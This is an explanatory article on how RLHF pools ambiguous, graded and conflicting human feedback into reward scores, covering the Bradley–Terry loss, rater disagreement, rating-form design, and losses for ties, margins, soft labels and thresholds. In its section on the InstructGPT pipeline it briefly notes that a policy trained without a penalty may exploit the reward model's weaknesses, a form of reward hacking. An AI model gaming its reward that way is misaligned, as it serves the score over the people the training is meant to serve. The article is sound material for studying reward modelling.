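# Aggregating ambiguous and multi-category human feedback in reward modelling

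## How human feedback becomes a reward score

Reward modelling trains an artificial intelligence system on human judgement when nobody can write down an exact rule for a good output. People judge samples of the system's output. A second model, the reward model, learns from those judgements to score any output, and further training then changes the system so that its outputs score higher. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

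RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that it is now one of several stages in training a language model. Newer methods reward answers that a program can check, such as the result of a calculation, while RLHF mostly covers style, tone and preferences that are hard to quantify, which programs cannot check.

Human feedback takes many forms. One person may find an answer slightly better than another, much better, or helpful but rude, while someone else closes the window without commenting. A standard reward model outputs a single number for each response. Aggregation is the problem of turning the varied feedback into that number.

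### The pipeline

The modern form of the method dates to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which describes training simulated robots and agents to play Atari games. Most people can recognise a good backflip, but few could write a formula that rewards one, so the researchers showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. People took three to five seconds on average to answer, and in some domains they found comparing clips easier than giving an absolute score.

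*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) applied the method to a language model that could answer almost any request. The resulting system, InstructGPT, set the pattern for much later work. The researchers started with prompts, the requests that people type in, most of which came from OpenAI's customers. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to some of these prompts, and the researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This produced a starting policy. In this field, a "policy" is the system being trained, seen as a rule for producing outputs.

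The policy then produced several candidate responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and human raters ranked four to nine of them at a time. Each ranking gives a comparison, or a judgement of which response is better, for every pair of responses in it, so ranking four responses gives six comparisons and ranking nine gives 36. The researchers trained the reward model on these comparisons. It was a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. In the final stage, the policy answered about 31,000 further prompts with no human involved. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to raise the scores, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting policy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that without such a penalty, a policy may exploit the reward model's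 weaknesses instead of improving.

The InstructGPT pipeline worked well enough that raters preferred the answers of its model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Anyone who criticises how the pipeline pools human feedback has to account for that result.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn comparisons into scores, the researchers needed an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, and *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default for training on pairwise data. Under this model the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their two scores. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. Then

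$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If A and B have equal scores, A has a 50% chance of being preferred. That chance rises to 73% if A leads by 1 and 88% if it leads by 2. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in two players' points is used to estimate how likely each is to win.

Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, with y⁺ for the response that the rater chose and y⁻ for the other, the loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) is

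$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big)$$

The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on score differences.

Now suppose that 100 raters compare the same two responses, and that 60 choose A and 40 choose B. Let d be the score of A minus the score of B. The total loss is

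$$-60\log\sigma(d) - 40\log\sigma(-d)$$

Raising d slightly lowers the first term at the rate 60(1 − σ(d)) and increases the second at the rate 40σ(d). The two rates balance when σ(d) = 0.6, and solving for d gives

$$d = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = 0.405$$

So a 60/40 split in favour of A gives A a score 0.405 higher than B's, which is the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks A. This lead reflects how many raters chose A, but not how strongly they preferred it. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, because adding 5 to every score leaves every difference, and so every probability, unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to fix the zero point by hand, setting it so that the human-written answers averaged zero.

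Practice differs from this calculation in two ways. First, hardly any comparison has 100 raters. To limit costs, most of the comparisons used to train InstructGPT were each labelled by only one contractor, so disagreement could show up only across many similar comparisons, if at all. Second, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that when several people judge the same pair, many developers take the majority vote before training. A 60/40 split and a 95/5 split then produce identical data, with one winner for the pair. Since every further increase in d reduces the loss on that pair, its data don't limit the gap to 0.405 or any other value.

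The last stage, policy training, determines how the gap in scores affects the policy's responses. In a common formulation, the policy maximises its expected score minus 1/β times its distance from the starting policy, where β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each response y by e raised to the power βr(x, y), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If the starting policy gives A and B equally often, the lead of 0.405 means that with β = 1, A appears 60% of the time and B 40%, which happens to match the raters. With β = 10, A appears about 98% of the time. Real training only approximates this solution, but a higher β should still favour A more. Halpern and colleagues warn that policy training can magnify aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model.

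Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, most often with direct preference optimisation. Liu and colleagues show that this method still makes the Bradley–Terry assumption but expresses the scores through the policy's own probabilities.

### Feedback that does not fit a comparison

The loss above needs a winner and a loser. Four kinds of feedback fit that form badly.

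Ordered categories are answers with a natural ranking, such as "slightly better" and "much better". Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from early work at Anthropic that did not allow ties. Developers usually binarise these answers, keeping the direction of the preference and dropping its strength. Some loss functions use the strength, but none has become standard. Christiano and colleagues let raters choose the better of two clips, call them equally good, or say that they could not be compared. The researchers used ties as 50/50 training targets and left out the pairs that raters could not compare.

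Unordered categories, such as "helpful", "rude" and "funny", name different qualities that don't fit on a single scale, and a response can be all three. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters eleven yes-or-no questions about individual outputs, including whether the output made things up, gave harmful advice or denigrated a protected group, along with a rating of overall quality from 1 to 7. They used the answers to compare finished models, and the reward model's loss has no term for any of them.

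It can also be unclear whether a piece of feedback expresses approval or disapproval. Lambert's examples of indirect feedback include time spent on a page, closing a tab and asking the model a question again. A person may close a tab because the answer was perfect or because it was useless. Somebody has to decide which it was before the event can be used in a comparison, and the loss treats that decision exactly like a rater's explicit choice.

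The last kind of label is one that different groups use differently. One group of raters may keep "much better" for extreme cases while another uses it freely, and people in one office may call a remark rude that people in another consider ordinary directness. The Bradley–Terry formula includes the prompt and the two responses but not the rater, so the same label counts as the same evidence whoever gave it.

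### Why raters disagree

Disagreement is common even among selected and trained raters. Those who produced the InstructGPT data agreed 72.6% of the time, and a separate group agreed 77.3%. Ouyang and colleagues call these rates quite high for such a complex task, though raters who chose by coin toss would agree half the time.

Very different patterns of disagreement can produce the same average agreement rate. An average of 73% could mean that raters split roughly 84 to 16 on every comparison. It could also mean that they all agreed on 45% of the comparisons and split evenly on the other 55%. The first pattern looks like occasional mistakes and the second like real disagreement, but we can only distinguish them by collecting repeated labels on the same items.

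Repeated labels for the same item don't show why raters disagree, and three possible reasons should be kept separate. The first is error. A rater may get tired, miss a false statement or misread what the writer of the prompt wanted (the InstructGPT raters were judging answers to other people's requests). The second is a difference in values, where two careful raters see the same qualities in a response but disagree about which matter most. The third is a difference in how raters use labels, where two people have the same opinion of a response but choose different labels for it.

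Raters may disagree because of errors, conflicting values or different ways of using the labels, and each cause needs a different response. Adding raters averages out errors if the errors are independent. When values conflict, adding raters only measures the size of the conflict more precisely, and someone still has to decide what the system should do about it. When raters use the labels differently, their labels need to be made comparable before pooling, because averaging the raw labels mixes opinions with labelling habits.

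As Halpern and colleagues describe it, the standard pipeline treats raters as interchangeable and every conflict between them as noise around one shared truth. They grant that this has worked well on tasks where people largely agree. Christiano and colleagues built this noise into their model by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. A more refined approach, which Liu and colleagues review, multiplies the score difference between two responses by a reliability number for each rater. That helps with careless raters, but as long as the number is positive, the model still assumes that everyone leans towards the same response, some more firmly than others. It therefore treats a careful rater who consistently prefers the other response as unreliable.

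Ouyang and colleagues wrote that when raters disagree, as theirs sometimes did, training towards the average preference may be undesirable. They suggested that one might want to give more weight to raters from a minority group when the text disproportionately affects that group.

### One hundred raters and two responses

To illustrate these problems together, suppose a user pastes in a household budget and asks why it does not add up. Response A is correct but blunt: "You counted the rent twice. Check your work next time." Response B is polite but vague. It compliments the user on keeping a budget and suggests rechecking the entries.

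One hundred raters, 50 from country X and 50 from country Y, compare responses A and B. Sixty slightly prefer A, each recorded as +1. Forty strongly prefer B, each recorded as −3. Of those forty, 32 also tick "rude" for response A.

| Raters | Slightly prefer A (+1) | Strongly prefer B (−3) | Mean answer | Bradley–Terry lead of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country X | 45 | 5 | +0.6 | 2.197 |
| Country Y | 15 | 35 | −1.8 | −0.847 |
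| All | 60 | 40 | −0.6 | 0.405 |

A wins the vote 60 to 40, but B wins on the mean because the 60 preferences for A are slight and the 40 for B are strong: (60 × 1 − 40 × 3) / 100 = −0.6. The mean depends on counting a strong preference as three times a slight one. That factor is disputable, but any factor above 1.5 would give the same winner.

The vote and the mean both favour A in country X and B in country Y. They disagree only when the two countries are pooled, and even then it depends on the share of raters from each. If fewer than a third of the raters came from X, and opinions within each country stayed the same, B would win the pooled vote too.

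The counts don't show why the forty chose B. Some may have skimmed and missed that B never names the mistake. Others may have noticed but still think courtesy matters more. "Strongly" or "rude" may also be a milder word in country Y than in X.

Each step between these raters and a trained policy keeps or discards part of the record. Binarising keeps the 60–40 split but discards the preference strengths. A majority vote before training keeps only the fact that A won. Pooling the raters removes their countries, and a single score cannot represent the 32 ticks. Information can also be lost during collection. If the raters' screen had offered only a button for A and a button for B, neither strengths nor ticks would have been recorded.

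## Designing the questions put to raters

A developer can ignore information that turns out to be useless, but cannot recover information that the raters' screen did not collect. Lambert calls the design of these screens more art than science, because few people have studied how small changes to them affect raters' answers.

One of the more detailed public rating forms comes from Nvidia. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of over 40,000 pairs of responses, with three to five raters per pair. Each rater scores both responses from 1 to 5 on correctness, coherence, complexity, length and overall helpfulness, ticks boxes for faults such as missing information, and writes 2 to 10 sentences to justify each helpfulness score. The rater then decides which response is better and by how much, and explains the choice in another sentence or two.

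The household budget example shows what each part of such a form can record. In that example, 60 raters slightly preferred the blunt response A and 40 strongly preferred the polite response B.

### Comparisons and ratings

A rating records how good the rater thinks each response is, whereas comparisons reveal only differences between scores. The budget raters' comparisons would therefore look the same whether they would be happy with both answers or with neither. Separate ratings from 1 to 7 would distinguish these cases, but raters often give both answers the same rating, which doesn't show a preference.

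Ratings and pairwise comparisons can contradict each other. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people rate a small language model's responses from 1 to 7 and, independently, compare pairs of them, with "equal" as a permitted answer. The researchers then converted the ratings into comparisons, counting the higher-rated response as the winner. The two methods agreed on only about 41% of the 500 pairs.

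Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and rankings picked opposite winners in 14% of pairs. In another 45%, one method gave "equal" and the other gave a winner. The paper's headline figure of about 60% disagreement combines the two, which makes the conflict sound worse than it is. People also disagree when they all use the same method. The paper checked how often one person's ranking matched the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring ratings against rankings by the same rule gives about 63%. The two calculations aren't exactly alike, but they suggest that changing the method added little to the existing disagreement between people.

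The choice of method had a clearer effect on evaluation. The researchers trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. GPT-3.5, rather than people, supplied the training feedback. When human evaluators compared the chosen responses with those of a reference system, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When the evaluators gave ratings instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5.0 for the rating-trained model.

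The guidelines for the newer Nvidia form avoid most such conflicts by having raters base the strength of their preference on the gap between their two helpfulness ratings. A gap of 0 to 1 means "slightly better" and a gap of 1 to 2 means "better". This makes the answers consistent, but the comparison is no longer an independent check on the ratings.

### Degrees, ties and "both bad"

A form needs more than two options to record how strongly raters feel. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) describes a four-point scale that separates strong from weak preferences, and Wang and colleagues use a six-point scale that runs from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better". Either scale would show whether a minority of raters felt more strongly than the majority.

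Raters' habits can also affect their answers more when the scale has more points. In the Nvidia data, raters from one contractor judged general, science and coding tasks, and their answers cluster around "better". Raters from another contractor judged tasks in other languages, and their answers cluster around the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first contractor may have trained its raters to give stronger judgements, and that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the responses differed less in quality. We can't tell from the answers alone which explanation is right.

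Neither the four-point nor the six-point scale includes a tie, so raters must pick a winner for every pair. This suits the usual loss (Bansal and colleagues dropped their ties before training). But raters in that study answered "equal" for 31% of pairs, and a scale without ties would have forced them to choose. If 21 of the 60 people who slightly preferred A would have chosen a tie when offered one, B would have won the budget vote by 40 to 39.

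A tie button is ambiguous, because people may press it when both responses are excellent, when both are useless or when they can't judge. A "both bad" button separates out one of these cases. Nvidia's form labels this button "Neither response is valid", but the researchers discard any pair for which even one rater chose it, so the reward model is not trained to recognise those responses as bad. Raters could not choose a tie on this form, but ties appear in the published data when the researchers average opposing answers, such as "A is slightly better" and "B is slightly better", and round the result to zero.

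Raters should also have a separate button for saying they cannot judge. Raters for GoEmotions, a collection of texts labelled by emotion, could mark a text as very unclear, and did so in 3,411 of 211,225 rows. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) argues that such an answer is neither a "no" to every emotion nor a missing answer. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a user study of six forms. All six let people leave a preference incomplete, but only some let them declare two options equal.

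### What raters disagree about

Knowing why raters disagree helps in deciding which further questions to ask them. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied the reasons in two datasets built mostly from real user requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each compared by four of its 189 raters. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs and roughly 1,000 raters, and three to five of them rated both responses in each pair from 1 to 5. The study counted a difference of 1 between the two ratings as a slight preference and any larger difference as a significant one.

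A pair counted as divided if the raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs were divided, and the budget example would be too. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it. The budget example would not belong to this smaller group, because no rater significantly preferred A.

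The researchers developed a list of ten causes from 100 divided pairs in each dataset. Three authors then coded 50 more pairs from each dataset to check that they applied the list consistently. A pair can have several causes, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
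| Style | Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
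| Errors | Mistakes or nonsense in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that over 75% of the disagreements reflect personal preferences or unclear prompts rather than random noise. But the "errors" in their table are mistakes in the responses, and the table has no row for tired or careless raters. Two responses nearly always differ in length or layout, so a researcher can usually find a matter of taste that might explain a split, even if one rater clicked the wrong button. The coders' agreement with each other was moderate, at 0.59 and 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study is good evidence that raters often have sensible grounds to disagree, but measuring how often they make mistakes would require showing the same raters the same pairs again.

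The researchers also tested whether standard reward models can detect these disagreements. A model that detects them should give two responses similar scores when raters are divided and very different scores when raters agree. The test measured how well small score gaps identified the divided pairs, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. Bradley–Terry models trained on majority votes got 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than guessing.

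Training on every individual answer instead of the majority vote didn't help, with results of 0.438 and 0.489. It made the MultiPref model less confident in general, but the model didn't learn which pairs called for less confidence. Even on pairs where raters agreed, the average probability it gave to its preferred response fell from 0.79 to 0.67. Reward models that output a spread of possible scores did better, reaching 0.648 on HelpSteer2.

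AI judges, language models that stand in for human raters when developers evaluate a system, had the same difficulty. The one the researchers tested picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which raters disagreed and 73% of those on which they agreed. The researchers also examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests scored by an AI judge. For 21 of these, some systems complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred the response that complied.

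### Asking for reasons

Separate questions about each quality can show why raters split. Suppose the form had asked which budget answer was more accurate and which was more courteous. Raters who chose B but said A was more accurate must have put courtesy first. Those who said B was just as accurate had probably missed that it never names the double-counted rent. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) reports a study in which 100 people judged 400 pairs of answers on which seemed more human and which they preferred. The researchers could count how often the majority preferred the answer that seemed less human.

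Tick boxes are quicker to fill in, but their wording affects what raters can report. In *Multi-Agent Synergy-Driven Iterative Visual Narrative Synthesis* (2025), professionals compared slide presentations and chose up to three reasons for their preference from a prepared list. The Nvidia boxes describe faults in each response, whichever one the rater prefers. In the budget example, if "rude" is offered only as a reason for preferring B, a rater who found A rude but chose it anyway can't say so.

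The list also limits what raters can report. The Nvidia form has boxes for contradictions, repetition and awkward phrasing but none for rudeness, so the 32 raters who called A rude would have had to lower its overall score or mention its tone in their written comments.

A blank checkbox is hard to interpret. If 8 of the 40 raters who preferred B left "rude" blank, they may have thought A was polite enough or skipped the question. One GoEmotions rater named a core emotion for only 184 of 1,677 texts, and *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* attributes much of this rater's apparent disagreement with others to the missing labels. Separate "yes" and "no" buttons would distinguish a "no" from a skipped question, but would require another click.

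Free text can capture reasons that the designers didn't foresee. It can also reveal errors, as when a rater chooses response B because "it found the mistake and was nice about it", but B didn't find the mistake. Writing down reasons may also change people's minds. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* showed people their earlier choices, asked them to explain each one in at least two or three sentences, and let them revise the choice if their reasoning had changed. Keeping both answers is the safest option, since the first may be closer to an ordinary user's reaction and the second to a considered opinion.

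Rules for written comments can also hide the fact that a rater is giving an opinion. Wang and colleagues told raters to avoid phrases such as "I think that" and to begin each helpfulness comment with a set sentence. This makes the comments easier to process, but a rater who writes "the response is rude" instead of "I found it rude" presents a personal reaction as a fact about the response.

### Instructions

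Instructions can make raters agree without changing their opinions. If the budget raters had been told to put accuracy above tone, many of the 40 might have chosen A while still finding it rude. A 90–10 vote under that instruction would mostly show that raters had followed the developer's priorities.

Developers often have good reasons for such rules. Wang and colleagues told raters to penalise responses in the wrong language and, for code, to consider whether it had enough comments. Clear rules can also reduce disagreement over ambiguous prompts, which were a factor in about a fifth of the divided pairs that Zhang and colleagues examined. But anyone who later uses the data needs to know the rules, so developers should store the instructions, and any changes made to them during collection, with the answers.

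### How many raters per item

With one rater per pair, disagreement is invisible. With n independent raters, drawn from a population in which a share p prefers A, the chance that they all agree and the pair looks uncontroversial is

$$p^n + (1-p)^n$$

For a 60–40 split, the chance that all raters give the same answer is 52% with two raters, 28% with three and 9% with five. For a 90–10 split, it is still 59% with five raters, and falls to 12% with 20. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) reports that three to five answers per item is common. That is enough to notice most fairly even splits, but a small minority will be missed more often than not.

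Measuring how evenly people are split takes more raters than detecting that they disagree. If 60% of the population prefers A and 40% prefers B, a majority of five raters will prefer B 32% of the time. The margin of error on the 60% figure is about 21 percentage points either way with 20 raters, and about 10 with 100.

The number of raters needed per item depends on what the developer wants to learn. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) examined how many are needed to measure polarisation and trace it to groups of raters. The estimates improved only slightly beyond 20 raters per item, and some uncertainty remained however many there were. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulations to study how many are needed to tell which of two AI models better matches human judgements. A measure based on average error needed at least 25 raters per item,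 even with 1,000 items. Another, which counted the items on which each model did better, gained more from extra items than from extra raters.

Using 20 raters per pair would be expensive for a training set, because 10,000 ratings would cover only 500 pairs instead of 10,000. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests assigning more raters to items that are likely to divide people and fewer to the rest. But the models in that study often underestimated disagreement on the items where opinions were most opposed, so this approach could miss some of the pairs that most need extra raters. Assigning 20 raters to each pair in a random sample would show roughly how many it missed.

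### Keeping individual answers

Collecting several answers helps little if the developer keeps only a merged one. Wang and colleagues keep the three answers for each pair that agree most, and drop the pair if those three differ by more than two points. In the budget example, the only possible answers are +1 for A and −3 for B, so at least three of any five raters agree exactly. The filter would therefore always keep three identical answers, which would be "A is slightly better" 68% of the time and "B is much better" the other 32%.

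After filtering, the Nvidia data scored 0.89 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. On the same measure, Zhang and colleagues found 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2 with the divided pairs left in. The projects used different raters and questions, and Wang and colleagues credit careful recruitment and quality control as well as filtering. Still, because filtering removed disagreement, the 0.89 is weak evidence of how much the raters agreed beforehand.

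Reward models trained on the filtered data beat earlier ones by about 10 percentage points on two benchmarks. A developer who stores every answer can apply the same filter and still go back to the originals. Zhang and colleagues could do their study only because the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 teams, who had previously published only merged answers, had kept the individual ones.

Each answer should also carry a rater identifier, a code that links one person's answers without naming them (though it can still raise privacy concerns). Identifiers make raters' habits visible. In GoEmotions, some raters consistently apply more labels per text than others, a pattern that can't be seen in the data without identifiers. If one of the 40 budget raters answers "much better" on nearly every pair, that answer means less than it would from someone who rarely uses it.

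Rater identifiers also affect how certain a result looks, because treating one person's repeated answers as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Pandita and colleagues simulated tests between two AI models, one of which matched human answers less well. In one dataset, the same 123 people had judged all 350 conversations for safety. With 5,000 ratings, the probability of seeing such a large difference between equally good models was 4.5% when the simulation kept each person's answers together, and 1.9% when it drew new raters for every conversation. In a dataset of online comments, where the same people had judged batches of 20, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

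### The cost of longer forms

Longer forms can tire raters and make their answers less reliable. *The urban right to AI* (2026) describes a project in which 18 people compared images of public spaces on six criteria. Showing all six at once increased fatigue and made the form harder to use. Showing three at random for each pair worked better, but each criterion then appeared in only about half of the comparisons. The project is useful evidence of the problem, but 18 people are too few to measure how much reliability falls with each extra question. The Nvidia form's agreement figure doesn't measure this either, because it comes from filtered data.

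Written answers are probably the biggest burden on raters, who write between 110 and 550 words per pair at the lengths Wang and colleagues asked for. A comparison with degrees of preference, a tie and a "both bad" button still takes one click, so it makes sense to offer these options on every pair. Developers could save the longer questions for pairs where the first few raters disagree. With three raters, though, that rule would skip 28% of the pairs that divide people 60 to 40, because all three raters would agree, so developers should also ask the longer questions about some pairs chosen at random.

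## Training on ordered categories: ties, degrees and thresholds

Raters can label a response "slightly better", "much better" or "about the same" compared with another, but the Bradley–Terry loss only accepts a winner and a loser. To use ties and degrees of preference, a developer must give each label a number and decide where that number goes in the formula. Researchers have tried several methods. In the household budget example, some methods give the blunt response A the higher score, and others the polite response B.

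In the formulas below, d is the score of response A minus the score of response B. Each formula gives the loss for one answer that favours A. For an answer that favours B, d changes sign.

### Ties

The simplest method is to binarise the labels and drop the ties. Some developers also drop weak preferences. Meta asked the raters for its Llama 3 model to choose among four strengths of preference. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that Meta then merged the two strongest categories and discarded the other two.

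Dropping ties makes the raters look more decisive than they were. Suppose 50 of 100 raters prefer A, 20 prefer B and 30 call the responses equal. Without the ties, the split is 50 to 20, and the Bradley–Terry loss gives A a reward lead of ln(50/20) = 0.916. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side, as Christiano and colleagues did, makes the split 65 to 35 and the lead 0.619.

A third option is to treat a tie as an outcome of its own, with its own probability. Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model in this way in 1967, and Davidson published another extension in 1970. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, apply the Rao–Kupper version to language models. It adds one parameter, θ, which is at least 1:

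$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(d - \ln\theta), \qquad P(B \succ A) = \sigma(-d - \ln\theta)$$

The remaining probability is that of a tie. With θ = 1, ties never happen and the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. A larger θ means A needs a larger lead before raters reliably notice it. The loss is the negative log probability of the rater's answer. The best fit to the 50–30–20 split is θ = 2 and d = 0.693, which reproduces all three percentages exactly.

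If people answer as this model describes but the form has no tie button, raters who see no difference have to pick a side. Liu, Ge and Zhu also prove that if these raters pick at random, an ordinary reward model underestimates every lead. In the example, random picks would turn the 30 ties into 15 votes for each side, so the reward model would learn a lead of 0.619 instead of 0.693. The error grows with θ. At θ = 5, a true lead of 1 comes out as 0.58, and a true lead of 4 as 3.08.

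These errors never change which of two responses scores higher, so they don't matter to a developer who only wants to pick the best of several answers. They do matter in policy training, which responds to the size of the lead. If the starting policy gives A and B equally often and β = 1, a lead of 1 makes A appear 73% of the time and a lead of 0.58 makes it appear 64%. Pushing harder towards high scores in training would not fully correct this, because small leads shrink proportionally more than large ones.

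### Margins and weights

Meta's Llama 2 (2023) used the strength of a preference by subtracting a margin m from the lead:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(d - m)$$

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists one set of margins that Meta tried: 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". With a margin of 3, the reward model has to score the preferred response 3 points further above the other to get the same loss as it would without a margin.

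Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, moved the number outside the logarithm, where it acts as a weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = -m\log\sigma(d)$$

With weights of 3, 2 and 1, a "much better" counts the same as three raters each saying "better" on a form without degrees. The weight makes the training step larger but doesn't require the preferred response's score to lead by any particular amount.

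In both methods, as in plain binarising, the loss keeps falling as d rises, so a "slightly better" label always pushes A's score up, even if A is already far ahead.

### Soft labels

A soft label turns the degree into a probability p that training should aim for:

$$\mathcal{L} = -p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$$

Afsharrad and colleagues give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example values of p for the same four levels. The loss is lowest when σ(d) = p, so "slightly better" now has a target lead of ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. If A is further ahead than that, training reduces the lead. The target for "significantly better" is 2.94. A tie has p = 0.5, which gives the same result as splitting the vote.

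Liu, Pan and colleagues offer a justification for scoring a slight preference as 0.75. They treat each label as an estimate of the share of the population that prefers A, and assume that the estimates are right on average, even if individual raters are far off. They compare the raters to the crowd in Francis Galton's 1907 account of a contest to guess the weight of an ox, where the average guess was one pound off. Under this assumption, they prove that finer labels have the same expected loss as plain wins and losses but less random variation, so a reward model should learn more from the same number of answers.

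The budget raters break the assumption because they used the scale to say how much they cared. If "slightly better" is 0.75 and "much better" is 0.95, the 60 who slightly prefer A and the 40 who strongly prefer B average 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.47. This is wrong as an estimate of the share who prefer A, which is 60%. Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer that response. This would give the label a fixed meaning, but it would also change the question. A rater who strongly prefers B but expects most people to prefer A would have to answer in favour of A.

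### Learned thresholds

Ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered answers, avoids choosing a number for each label in advance. Picture d as a position on a line, with cut points, or thresholds, that divide the line into categories. A rater's impression of d is a little noisy, and the rater gives the label for the stretch of line on which the impression falls. With thresholds ζ₁ < ζ₂ < ζ₃ on A's side and three degrees of preference, the chances of the mildest and strongest answers are

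$$P(\text{A slightly better}) = \sigma(\zeta_2 - d) - \sigma(\zeta_1 - d), \qquad P(\text{A much better}) = 1 - \sigma(\zeta_3 - d)$$

The "A better" category lies between ζ₂ and ζ₃, and the tie category lies between −ζ₁ and ζ₁. The loss is again the negative log probability of the rater's answer. Training adjusts the thresholds and the scores together. Afsharrad and colleagues tried mirrored thresholds, so that "A much better" and "B much better" need equally large score differences, and thresholds that could differ between the two sides. They also tried a loss that adds a penalty for every threshold on the wrong side of d.

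The Rao–Kupper model is the special case of this method with three answers (A, tie and B) and mirrored thresholds, where ζ₁ = ln θ.

Learning the thresholds still leaves a choice of how strongly to penalise large ones. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a reward model puts every training answer in the right category, multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same factor can always lower the loss further. They therefore add a penalty, and its best strength varied with the model and dataset.

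### One answer under each loss

Suppose the reward model currently gives A a lead of 1, and one rater says A is either slightly better or much better. For each answer, the table shows the loss and the push, which is how fast the loss falls as A's lead grows and is what training responds to. The thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 are illustrative.

| Method | "Slightly": loss | "Slightly": push | "Much": loss | "Much": push |
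|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binarised | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Margin of 1 or 3 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| Weight of 1 or 3 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Soft label of 0.75 or 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Thresholds | 1.41 | 0.00 | 1.70 | 0.82 |

The soft label gives "slightly better" a higher loss than "much better" but a far smaller push. A lead of 1 is already close to the target of 1.10 for "slightly better", and the remaining loss comes from the uncertainty in a 75% chance. The threshold method gives "slightly better" no push because a lead of 1 is exactly in the middle of that category. If A led by 2, the first three methods would still push the lead up after a "slightly better" rating, while the soft label and the thresholds would push it down.

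### The hundred raters again

Each method would produce the lead that minimises its total loss over all 100 budget raters. The last column shows what that lead would be if the 40 who chose "much better" for B meant what the other 60 mean by "slightly better".

| Method | A's lead, answers as given | A's lead if the 40 meant "slightly" |
|---|---|---|
| Binarised | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Tie model, θ = 5 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
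| Margins of 1 and 3 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Weights of 1 and 3 | −0.69 | 0.41 |
| Soft labels of 0.75 and 0.95 | −0.12 | 0.20 |
| Thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 | −0.43 | 0.23 |
| Thresholds at 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

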